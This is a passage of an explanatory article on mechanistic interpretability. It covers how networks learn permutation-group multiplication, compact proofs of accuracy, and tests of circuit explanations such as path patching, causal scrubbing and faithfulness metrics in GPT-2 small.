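Suppose three cards lie in slots 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to rearrange them: leave them alone, swap two of them (three ways), or move all three around in a cycle (two ways). Doing one rearrangement after another always gives the same result as one of the six, and each rearrangement can be undone by one of the six (a swap undoes itself). A collection of operations like this is called a group, and this one is S₃. The 120 permutations of five objects form S₅. Addition modulo p also gives a group, but a simpler one, because the order in which the numbers are added doesn't matter.

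Let xy mean "first y, then x". Suppose y moves the card in slot 1 to slot 2, the card in slot 2 to slot 3 and the card in slot 3 to slot 1, and x swaps the cards in slots 1 and 2. Under xy, the card that starts in slot 1 goes to slot 2 and back to slot 1, the one that starts in slot 2 goes to slot 3 and stays there, and the one that starts in slot 3 goes to slot 1 and then to slot 2. So xy swaps the cards in slots 2 and 3, while yx swaps the cards in slots 1 and 3.

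A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the two rearrangements that leave the card in slot 3 where it is. Its cosets divide the group into equal parts. One kind of coset sorts the six rearrangements by where they send the card in slot 3, with two rearrangements for each destination, and the other sorts them by which card they bring to slot 3.

A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The six permutations in S₃ can be pictured as rearranging the corners of an equilateral triangle centred at the origin. Each is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. This representation is irreducible, meaning that it does not split into smaller ones, because no line through the centre stays in place under all six operations. The corresponding shape for S₅ has five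 corners in four dimensions, and its 4 × 4 matrices make up the standard representation. Another irreducible representation, the sign, assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

### The case for matrices

Both teams used networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes ReLU(l(x) + r(y)), where l and r are lists with one number for every permutation. A third list, u, contains the neuron's output weights, one for each possible answer z.

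Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them to get ρ(xy), then multiplies ρ(xy) by the inverse of ρ(z) for each possible answer z. The logit for z is the trace of the resulting matrix, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. If z is correct, this matrix is the identity, which has the largest trace. For the triangle, the identity has a trace of 2, each reflection has a trace of 0, and each of the other rotations has a trace of −1. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition is a special case in which every matrix is a rotation by the angle wa.

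In their main S₅ network, Chughtai and colleagues found only the standard and sign representations. The input weights used 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, one for each of the 16 entries of the standard representation's 4 × 4 matrices and one for the sign. The traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The entries of ρ(xy) explained only 11.3% of the variance in the activations of the neurons for the standard representation, but the network depended on them. Removing them raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 of a uniform guess, while removing the much larger parts that reflected x or y alone had no effect. The team found similar patterns in MLPs and transformers trained on seven different groups.

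These findings identify the representations, but they don't explain how ReLU neurons could multiply two matrices. Chughtai and colleagues extracted ρ(xy) from the activations almost perfectly, but ρ(xy) is only another way of writing the answer. Its presence is therefore weak evidence that the network found the answer by matrix multiplication.

### The case for cosets

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the permutations of six objects. They noticed that l and r, which the neurons received before the ReLU, took only a few distinct values, and that permutations in the same coset of some subgroup had nearly the same value. They then searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ and all 1,455 of S₆ for the best match to each neuron. By their measure, more than 99.2% of the neurons varied less within cosets than overall, and most hardly varied within them at all. Deleting the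 neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

A neuron of this kind can check whether xy moves the card in slot 3 to slot 1. Give slots 1, 2 and 3 the values 1, 0 and −1. Let l(x) be the value of the slot from which x brings a card to slot 1, and let r(y) be minus the value of the slot to which y moves the card in slot 3. If these are the same slot, xy moves the card from slot 3 to slot 1, and the neuron's total input is zero. So if the neuron fires, xy does not make that move, and the output weights can lower the logits of all permutations that do. The neuron outputs zero when its total input is negative, so other neurons must cover those cases. S₅ has 25 pairs of starting and ending slots, and knowing which of these moves a permutation makes is enough to identify it.

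Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation. They argued that traces correlate with the logits because the network in effect counts the cosets that xy and z share. For the standard representation, the trace is one less than the number of objects that xy and z send to the same place, so it is closely related to the number of shared cosets. They also ran several interventions on the networks, and all gave the results they expected.

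Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, identified several gaps in this account. Many choices of l and r cancel when xy is in the right coset, but some would also give totals near zero when it isn't, making the neuron useless. The account explains little about the output weights and nothing about the bias, which was large in practice. It also doesn't explain why each neuron uses only one irreducible representation. For example, adding a constant to every value in l would keep l constant on each coset but introduce a second representation.

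### A small set of vectors

In the triangle example, each matrix moves the three corners onto one another. If b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the vectors from the centre to the corners, then ρ(y)b₃ is always one of these three vectors. Wu and colleagues found such sets of vectors in the weights of trained networks. They call them ρ-sets, and in the best-behaved networks each neuron has the form

l(x) = bᵢ · ρ(x)a

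r(y) = −a · ρ(y)bⱼ

u(z) = −bᵢ · ρ(z)bⱼ

The vectors bᵢ and bⱼ come from the set, and a is another vector, shared by all neurons in the circuit. Each ordered pair (bᵢ, bⱼ) has its own neuron, or group of neurons that act as one. There are nine pairs for the triangle and 25 for the standard representation of S₅.

The slot values 1, 0 and −1 in the card example are the products a · b₁, a · b₂ and a · b₃ for one choice of a. With that choice, take the same x and y as before. Only three of the nine neurons fire. One counts against answers that move a card from slot 1 to slot 2, with strength 1, and another against moves from slot 2 to slot 1, also with strength 1. The third counts against answers that leave the card in slot 2 where it is, with strength 2. The correct answer does none of these things. If the vectors are scaled so that u(z) is −2/3 for answers that make the neuron's move and 1/3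 for the rest, the logits are:

| Answer | Trace of matrices | Vector-set circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Swap slots 2 and 3 (correct) | 2 | 1.33 |
| Swap slots 1 and 2 | −1 | −0.67 |
| Swap slots 1 and 3 | −1 | −0.67 |
| No change | 0 | −0.67 |
| Cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Cycle 1 → 3 → 2 → 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

Both methods pick the right answer but rank the wrong ones differently. Even so, the traces explain 80% of the variance in the vector-set logits, so the 84.8% that Chughtai and colleagues found is weak evidence that a network computes traces. Similarly, the clock formula explained most of the variance in the logits of a pizza network, which uses a different algorithm.

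The new account implies both earlier observations. Each value of l or r is a weighted sum of the entries of one irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. Every y in a given coset sends bⱼ to the same vector ρ(y)bⱼ, so r has the same value across the coset, as Stander and colleagues found. The same holds for l. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that a list of values with both properties must come from such a set of vectors. For the input weights of a single neuron, their account is therefore equivalent to the two earlier ones combined. It also describes how a neuron's output weights depend on its input weights and how the neurons work together.

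It also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation of S₅ much more often than the other irreducible representation with 4 × 4 matrices, a difference that had puzzled the researchers. The smallest vector set for the standard representation has five vectors and so needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has ten and needs 100. The largest representation would need 400, and none of the 50 networks learned it. This accounts for general tendencies, but not for what a particular network will learn. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the choice of representations, which varies between random seeds, as an open problem. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) addresses the theory of such learning for finite groups in general.

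### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their account with a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input, but someone who understands the network should be able to do it with less computation. The method turns an explanation into a program that computes a percentage from the network's weights, with a proof that the true accuracy is never lower. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), such proofs can be used to assess both an explanation's accuracy, by how high the bound is, and its simplicity, by how little computation the proof needs.

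Gross and colleagues developed the method on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. They attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy the number they attend to. Running a network on every input took about 2⁴⁷ operations. A proof that used part of this explanation checked only inputs with at most three different numbers, ignoring their order. It took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%. Proofs that relied on more of the explanation took about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guaranteed only about 70%.

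The loss comes from the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. A proof has to assume these parts take the worst possible values, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. A good bound holds however these parts combine, so it is strong evidence that they don't matter much.

### Four steps to a guarantee

For the permutation networks, the program, or verifier, works as follows:

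1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network whose weights follow the proposed algorithm exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, it calculates a minimum for the idealised network's margin, the amount by which the correct logit exceeds every other.
3. It calculates a maximum for how much the difference between the real and idealised logits could reduce that margin.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin in step 2 is larger than the error in step 3. The real network must be right on all of them.

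In the card example, the idealised margin is 1. If every logit in the real network is less than 0.5 from its ideal value, the correct answer still wins. The verifier must give a valid bound even if the explanation is wrong, so a false explanation can lower the bound but can't raise it above the true accuracy.

Step 2 takes very little computation under the vector-set account. In a perfect vector-set network, the logit for z depends only on how z differs from the correct answer, so the margin is the same for every x and y, and one run of the idealised network is enough instead of 14,400. Most of the remaining computation is in step 3. The time for the whole procedure grows with the square of the group's size, compared with the cube for checking every input.

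Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and compared three verifiers:

| Verifier | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Vector sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The vector-set bound averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the rest. The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45% did not fit the account. In some, the vector a differed between neurons, and these networks also had higher losses and larger weights. In others, neurons were missing for some pairs of vectors. The mean bound on the remaining 55% was 91.7%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall average.

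This split shows that the method can expose gaps that other evidence misses, although it is not an independent test, because the verifier itself checks whether a is constant and whether the neurons are properly balanced. All the networks answered correctly and had the properties that the two earlier teams had described, so those findings gave no reason to suspect that nearly half of the networks worked differently. Failures were more common for some other groups, such as A₅, the even permutations of five objects, where 78% of the networks did not fit the account.

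The time saved is modest, and it does not account for the work of finding the explanation. An automated procedure assigned vectors to the neurons, and the researchers ran it several times for each network and kept the version with the best bound. This is legitimate because a proof is valid however it was found, but the 0.75 seconds measure only the time needed to check an explanation.

### The same interventions without cosets

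The interventions that had supported the coset account turned out to be much less specific than they looked. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from itself and the one containing only 0, so the coset account cannot apply. The table gives the mean accuracy over 128 networks of each kind:

| Intervention | S₅ | Addition modulo 53 |
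|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of l and r | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of only one of them | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Stander and colleagues had considered the absolute value test especially strong evidence because it reduced the loss, which the matrix account did not predict. The loss also fell in the modulo 53 networks, from 0.071 to 0.0045. Wu and colleagues explain that ReLU(t) is half of t plus half of its absolute value, and that in a vector-set circuit the t/2 terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Using the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, which lowers the loss by making a network that is already right more confident.

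The modulo 53 networks may give similar results because their mechanism really is similar to using cosets. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks trained on modular addition rely on approximate cosets, and that this unites them with the permutation networks. Even if they are right, the interventions would support this broader family of algorithms and couldn't show that a network uses exact cosets.

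A more specific test would have been to patch in l(x) from another permutation, changing which coset the original permutation seems to belong to, and compare the effect with the algorithm's prediction. Testing coset membership alone would still not distinguish the coset account from the vector-set account, because the vector-set account entails the coset account.

### What a failed bound means

A bound of 0% does not refute an explanation. The coset account is true but incomplete, and networks for which it gave a bound of 0% were almost perfectly accurate. The bound was zero because the account leaves so much unspecified that the worst case consistent with it has very low accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained networks without a bias for this test, since the coset account doesn't mention one, and the bound was still zero. They add that turning an informal explanation into a verifier involves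 choices, and that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

The bound also depends on what one chooses to prove. For the S₅ networks, the same approach gave no useful guarantee about loss, which takes the networks' confidence into account, even where it gave a good guarantee about accuracy.

Noise is a more general problem. In the transformers that find the largest number, the attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices, each of which is well approximated by a simple pattern. The small errors in these approximations mostly cancel in the real network, but a proof that doesn't multiply the matrices must allow for all of them adding up. Gross and colleagues found that this made the possible error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound on accuracy became useless. They suspect that such cancellation often has no short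 explanation. If so, a network could follow a simple algorithm very closely and still have no short proof of its accuracy.

### Attempts to scale up

In *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross said he had found no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, but he gave an example of the difficulty. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, but confirming this for a particular collection means comparing every pair. He suggested changing networks so that what works on average works systematically, and mentioned projects that try to remove useless noise by further training. He also said that running a network on every input takes about a minute and a half for a network that finds the largest of four numbers, but for 20 numbers would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

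Another obstacle is that researchers have had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to generate one from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of many layers at once. The crosscoder lists the features active on each input and uses them to predict the activations in each layer. The proof then has to bound how far the real activations can diverge from these predictions as they pass through the network. Much of the possible error arises where several features feed into the same neuron, because applying a ReLU to their sum is not the same as applying it to each one and adding the results.

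*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* tested this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes short stories. On average, the strongest feature supplied 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. A penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without it. This simplifies the calculation, and the bounds for individual MLP layers were informative, but the paper reports that the errors are still too large for any useful guarantee about the whole model.

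The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, is more pessimistic about the long run. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC describes its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. But it considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, and sees compact proofs mainly as a step towards alternatives. Gross and colleagues also mention one alternative, replacing the worst case with an estimate of what typically happens. This would avoid the problem of errors that cancel in practice, but it would no longer guarantee the result.

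## Evidence from ablation and patching: circuits in language models

Nobody has yet proved a useful accuracy bound for a whole language model, so the evidence for circuits in these models comes mostly from ablation and patching. Researchers have studied one circuit in GPT-2 small this way more than any other. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and it has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

### Choosing between Mary and John

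In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random first names, places and objects.

Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

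Wang and colleagues propose that the model follows three steps:

1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They attribute these steps to 26 attention heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | the token after the first "John" | the first "John" | records which token came before |
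| Duplicate token | 3 | the second "John" | the first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | the second "John" | the token after the first "John" | gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | the last token | the second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | the last token | "Mary" | copies the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | the last token | "Mary" | lowers the score of the name |
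| Backup name mover | 8 | the last token | varies | copies the name if the name movers are ablated |

Induction heads usually continue a repeated pattern. If "John" was followed by "went" earlier in a text, they raise the score of "went" when "John" comes up again. In this circuit they seem to have another use, indicating where "John" first appeared.

### Tracing paths back from the output

Wang and colleagues found the heads by starting at the output and working backwards. Ordinary activation patching can't isolate a head's direct effect on the output, because changing one head also changes every later head that reads from it. Suppose head A outputs 1, a later head B outputs three times A's output, and the logit difference is their sum, 4. If we patch A to 0, B also falls to 0, and the logit difference drops by 4. If we hold B at 3 while patching A, the logit difference drops by only 1,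 which is A's direct effect.

Path patching, the technique they introduced, makes this separation in a real model. It needs a second sentence from the same template with three unrelated names, so that the grammar stays the same but no name repeats. To test the path from one head to some receiving part of the model:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save all the activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, with the head under study set to its value from the three-name sentence and all other heads frozen at their original values. Recompute the MLP layers and record what the receiving part would now get.
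3. Run the original sentence once more, give the receiving part what was recorded, and let everything after it respond normally.

The change in the logit difference measures how much the path matters. When the output was the receiving part, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching three of them, the name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching the two negative name movers raised it, because they normally work against the right answer.

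Next, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries, which determine where the name movers attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. When they patched the paths from these heads to the queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They repeated the search on the values of the S-inhibition heads and found the duplicate token and induction heads, then on the keys of the induction heads and found the previous token heads.

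### What the heads pass on

Path patching locates the heads that matter for choosing a name and the routes between them, but it doesn't identify what information passes along those routes. Wang and colleagues separately tested parts of the proposed algorithm, in which the model finds, removes and outputs names.

Their evidence for the last step, copying, comes partly from the weights. They took the vector for a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the matrix that determines what a name mover head writes, and converted the result to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

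For the second step, they asked whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the repeated name itself or the place where it first appeared. They patched in the outputs of these heads from sentences that changed one or both. For example, switching the first two names changes the position of the repeated name but not its identity. The resulting logit differences were:

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
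|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone is enough to make the model prefer "John", while reversing the name signal alone is not. "Remove any name that appears twice" is therefore only a loose description of the algorithm, since most of the effect comes from something closer to "don't attend to that position". Adding text before the names left the logit difference almost unchanged, which suggests that the position signal encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John". The patches are good evidence about the algorithm because each one changes a single proposed variable and produces a graded effect on the answer.

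The account also predicts errors. If the model relies on repetition, it should make more errors when both names appear twice. To test this, Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before John hands over the gift. The model then wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. But step 2, taken literally, would remove both names, and the model was still right about three times out of four, so it must have another way to tell the names apart. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

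Other parts of the algorithm are not fully explained. Wang and colleagues did not examine the weights to confirm that duplicate token heads compare tokens, and they do not explain how induction heads come to signal a position. They also left the MLP layers out of their analysis, although ablating all the MLP layers after the first leaves the model unable to do the task.

### Three scores for one circuit

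To test whether the 26 heads are enough, Wang and colleagues ablated all the other heads by replacing each one's activation with its average over three-name sentences built from the same template. This removes information about which name is which but keeps the information that a name comes next. The logit difference fell by 0.46 (the circuit's faithfulness score), to 87% of the full model's.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out part of what the model uses. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, and either is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one copy is perfectly faithful. We can expose the omission by ablating that copy in both the circuit and the full model. The circuit can then no longer produce the answer, but the model still can, using the other copy.

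Completeness generalises this test by requiring that ablating any subset of the circuit's heads affect the circuit and the full model equally. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small discrepancies. The circuit failed the most demanding version of the test, in which a search chose heads one at a time to maximise the discrepancy. This search found subsets with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

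Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute something. Some heads matter only when others are missing, so the test allows a suitable set of other heads to be removed first. Removing each head then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original difference, which is a low threshold.

Wang and colleagues also tested a 13-head circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers and the heads with less distinct attention patterns. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. By faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be the better explanation. It did worse on completeness tests using random subsets and whole classes of heads, though the step-by-step search found similarly large discrepancies for both circuits.

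### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues included the backup name movers in the circuit after an unexpected ablation result. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had changed what they did. Some that had contributed little became the main contributors. The negative name movers lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them began to raise it.

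Wang and colleagues picked the eight strongest heads that did not belong to another class. Four of them behave much like name movers even when nothing is ablated, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to "John". Wang and colleagues suggest that the backup behavior comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors backups, but they did not test this. McGrath and colleagues in 2023, and Rushing and Nanda in 2024, studied this kind of compensation, often called self-repair, in other language models.

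Self-repair makes a small ablation effect hard to interpret, because the ablated component may do nothing or may do a great deal that other components can replace. Path patching avoids this problem when it measures direct effects on the output, because the other heads are frozen and cannot respond. Self-repair also makes it harder to decide which heads belong in a complete circuit. The backup heads help the 26-head circuit match the model under ablation, but they contribute mainly when other heads are ablated, so someone who wants to know how the intact model chooses "Mary" may reasonably leave them out.

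### Swapping whatever should not matter

Faithfulness scores test a set of parts but don't test an explanation of what those parts do. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test the explanation. A researcher first draws a simple diagram of the proposed computation and specifies which part of the network corresponds to each step. The test then swaps inputs at the points where the diagram implies they are interchangeable.

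Take a network that receives three numbers and should answer yes if either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two checks, and part C is irrelevant. One run goes as follows:

1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is yes.
2. Start with D. If the hypothesis is right, only the result of the combined check matters here, so pick a random input with the same result, such as (8, 0, 4).
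3. Move back to A and B. For A, pick an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 1, 1). For B, pick one that agrees on the second number, such as (2, 1, 6).
4. For C, and for any number that is supposed to be irrelevant to A or B, use a random input.
5. Compute A, B and C from these different inputs, feed the results to D, and record the network's answer.

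The answer should still be yes, because A has received a 9. The researcher averages the loss over many such runs and compares it with the original network's loss. A score of 100% means the swaps did not raise the average loss, and 0% means the loss is as high as when the correct labels are shuffled at random.

Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the hypothesis, two heads check that there are equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and that the string starts with an opening one, and a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The score was 88% when the hypothesis included details of how the first two heads work, 84% when it included details of the third head instead, and 72% when it included both. A single run of the last test could combine activations from 51 different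 inputs.

They also tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model. In this account, one head records the previous token and another uses the record to find what came next. The account preserved only 35% of the model's performance on text where induction is likely to help. This rose to 86% after they allowed the induction head to compare three tokens in a row instead of one and made some other additions, so the mechanism was more complicated than many people had thought.

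Scores like these need careful interpretation because a vaguer hypothesis allows fewer swaps. The hypothesis that "the network computes the answer from its input" would score 100% because it allows no swaps that affect the output. Comparing scores is informative only when the hypotheses are similarly detailed.

Causal scrubbing can also pass a wrong hypothesis. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, it can't show which one a component detects. It tests only whether a component treats the right inputs as equivalent, not how the component encodes the result. It can also miss mechanisms that cancel each other out. For example, a hypothesis about IOI that left out the negative name movers could overestimate how much the name movers achieve, and this error could offset the omission of other components. Redwood Research suggests testing a hypothesis by letting an opponent add details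 to it in whatever way changes the score most.

The test is also limited by its data. A hypothesis may imply that two texts are interchangeable if they have the same names in the same positions, but the dataset may contain only one such text, leaving nothing to swap it with. For continuous quantities, the basic version does not swap values that are nearly but not exactly equal.

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged under the hypothesis being tested, so a hypothesis with finer distinctions than the network's can pass easily. Interchange interventions can also insert a value that should change the answer.

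One of the method's developers later described its main contribution as negative results. He wrote in a comment on the original post that the results had led the team to abandon interpretability, that the method's scores for IOI were mediocre, and that he doubted anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy scale. A commenter pointed out in reply that the method had worked on small networks and that the account of modular addition had held up quite well.

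### How automated searches choose edges

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand. Automated methods usually treat the model as a graph whose edges carry the output of one head or MLP layer to the input of a later one. Khadka (2026) reports in *MechRL* that GPT-2 small has about 32,000 such edges.

ACDC, a method from Conmy and colleagues, tests edges one by one, working backwards from the output. It replaces the signal on each edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names, and deletes the edge if the model's predictions barely change. Edge attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge in a few passes, then keeps the edges with the highest scores. Other methods learn a mask over all the edges by gradient descent.

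Each of these methods must start over for every new task. Khadka instead used reinforcement learning to train a single program to prune the graph for twelve tasks. The program starts from the 3,000 edges with the highest gradient-based scores and is rewarded for deleting edges while keeping the predictions close to the full model's. Khadka then applied it to seven other tasks without further training. For choosing between "he" and "she", it kept 628 edges and scored 0.997 for faithfulness, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score with every edge cut. For a simple syllogism, it kept 1,175 edges and scored 0.826. A little extra training reduced this circuit to 290 edges and raised its score to 0.920. The program found most of the heads that earlier researchers had named. However, searching separately for each task still gives smaller circuits with less computation.

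Redundancy complicates all such searches. If either of two edges is enough for the task, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, so the circuit it returns depends partly on the order of testing. The searches also use a score to decide what to keep, so any fault in the score affects which circuits they find.

### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then rescored the IOI circuit with several methods.

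Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially. Replacing activations with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. Ablating at every token, instead of sparing the tokens where each head is supposed to act, also lowered the scores. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated edges at specific tokens, had a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

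A circuit's score can even depend on whether we average the logit differences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. If we average first, both have a mean of 2.5 and the circuit scores 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, with a mean of 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by calculating the percentages first.

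The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores could span up to 50 percentage points.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also reports extreme scores. On a scale where 1 means a match with the full model, a circuit in a Pythia model scored 3.48 and one in a Gemma model scored 0.07. As the researchers added more features to the circuits, the scores moved slowly and unevenly towards 1.

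Some of this variation is legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including the information that a name should come next, while setting it to its average over similar sentences keeps that information. A circuit tested with zeros therefore has to explain why the model outputs a name at all, but a circuit tested with averages only has to explain which name the model chooses. The replacement value mattered in the same way in the small XOR network.

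Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only relative to a particular ablation and metric. They support this with tiny transformers compiled from known programs. In one of these networks, an edge carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input, so the edge was essential under zero ablation but superfluous under patching from another input. When they used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried could recover it perfectly.

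Their argument doesn't justify a score that changes with the order of averaging, or a circuit that is right on average only because its errors on different prompts cancel. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating patching experiments on several sets of prompts and reporting how much the results vary.

### Three tests of an ideal circuit

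A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what a bad circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
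- **Independence.** Once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance. Otherwise, some relevant information must lie outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge known to be useless. To get useless edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and then removed one edge from each.

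They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models. The four were the IOI circuit, one for continuing repeated sequences (induction), one for completing Python documentation (Docstring), and one for sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", where the next number should be greater than 73 (Greater-Than).

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
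|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

Passing a test means only that the data did not reveal a violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss one. The equivalence test is also unusually strict because it counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit whose logit difference was always 0.01 lower than the model's would therefore fail.

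The minimality results are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. A good fraction of the parts presented as responsible for each task were therefore dispensable.

The circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing the same number of edges from the rest of the model. So the researchers had found real structure in the model, though they had not correctly identified which edges belonged to it.

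One result casts doubt on removal as a test. Shi and colleagues found that, for IOI and Greater-Than, patching the whole model with activations from a corrupted prompt did less damage than patching the circuit alone. Patching every activation is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt, so it behaves normally, whereas patching only the circuit makes the model combine signals from two different prompts. The effect disappeared when zeros replaced the corrupted-prompt activations.

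### Seventy-five circuits for copying

If searches return different circuits for one task, the model may be using several mechanisms, or the circuits may be different descriptions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested these two explanations on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a sequence, so after a prompt of the form "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict D.

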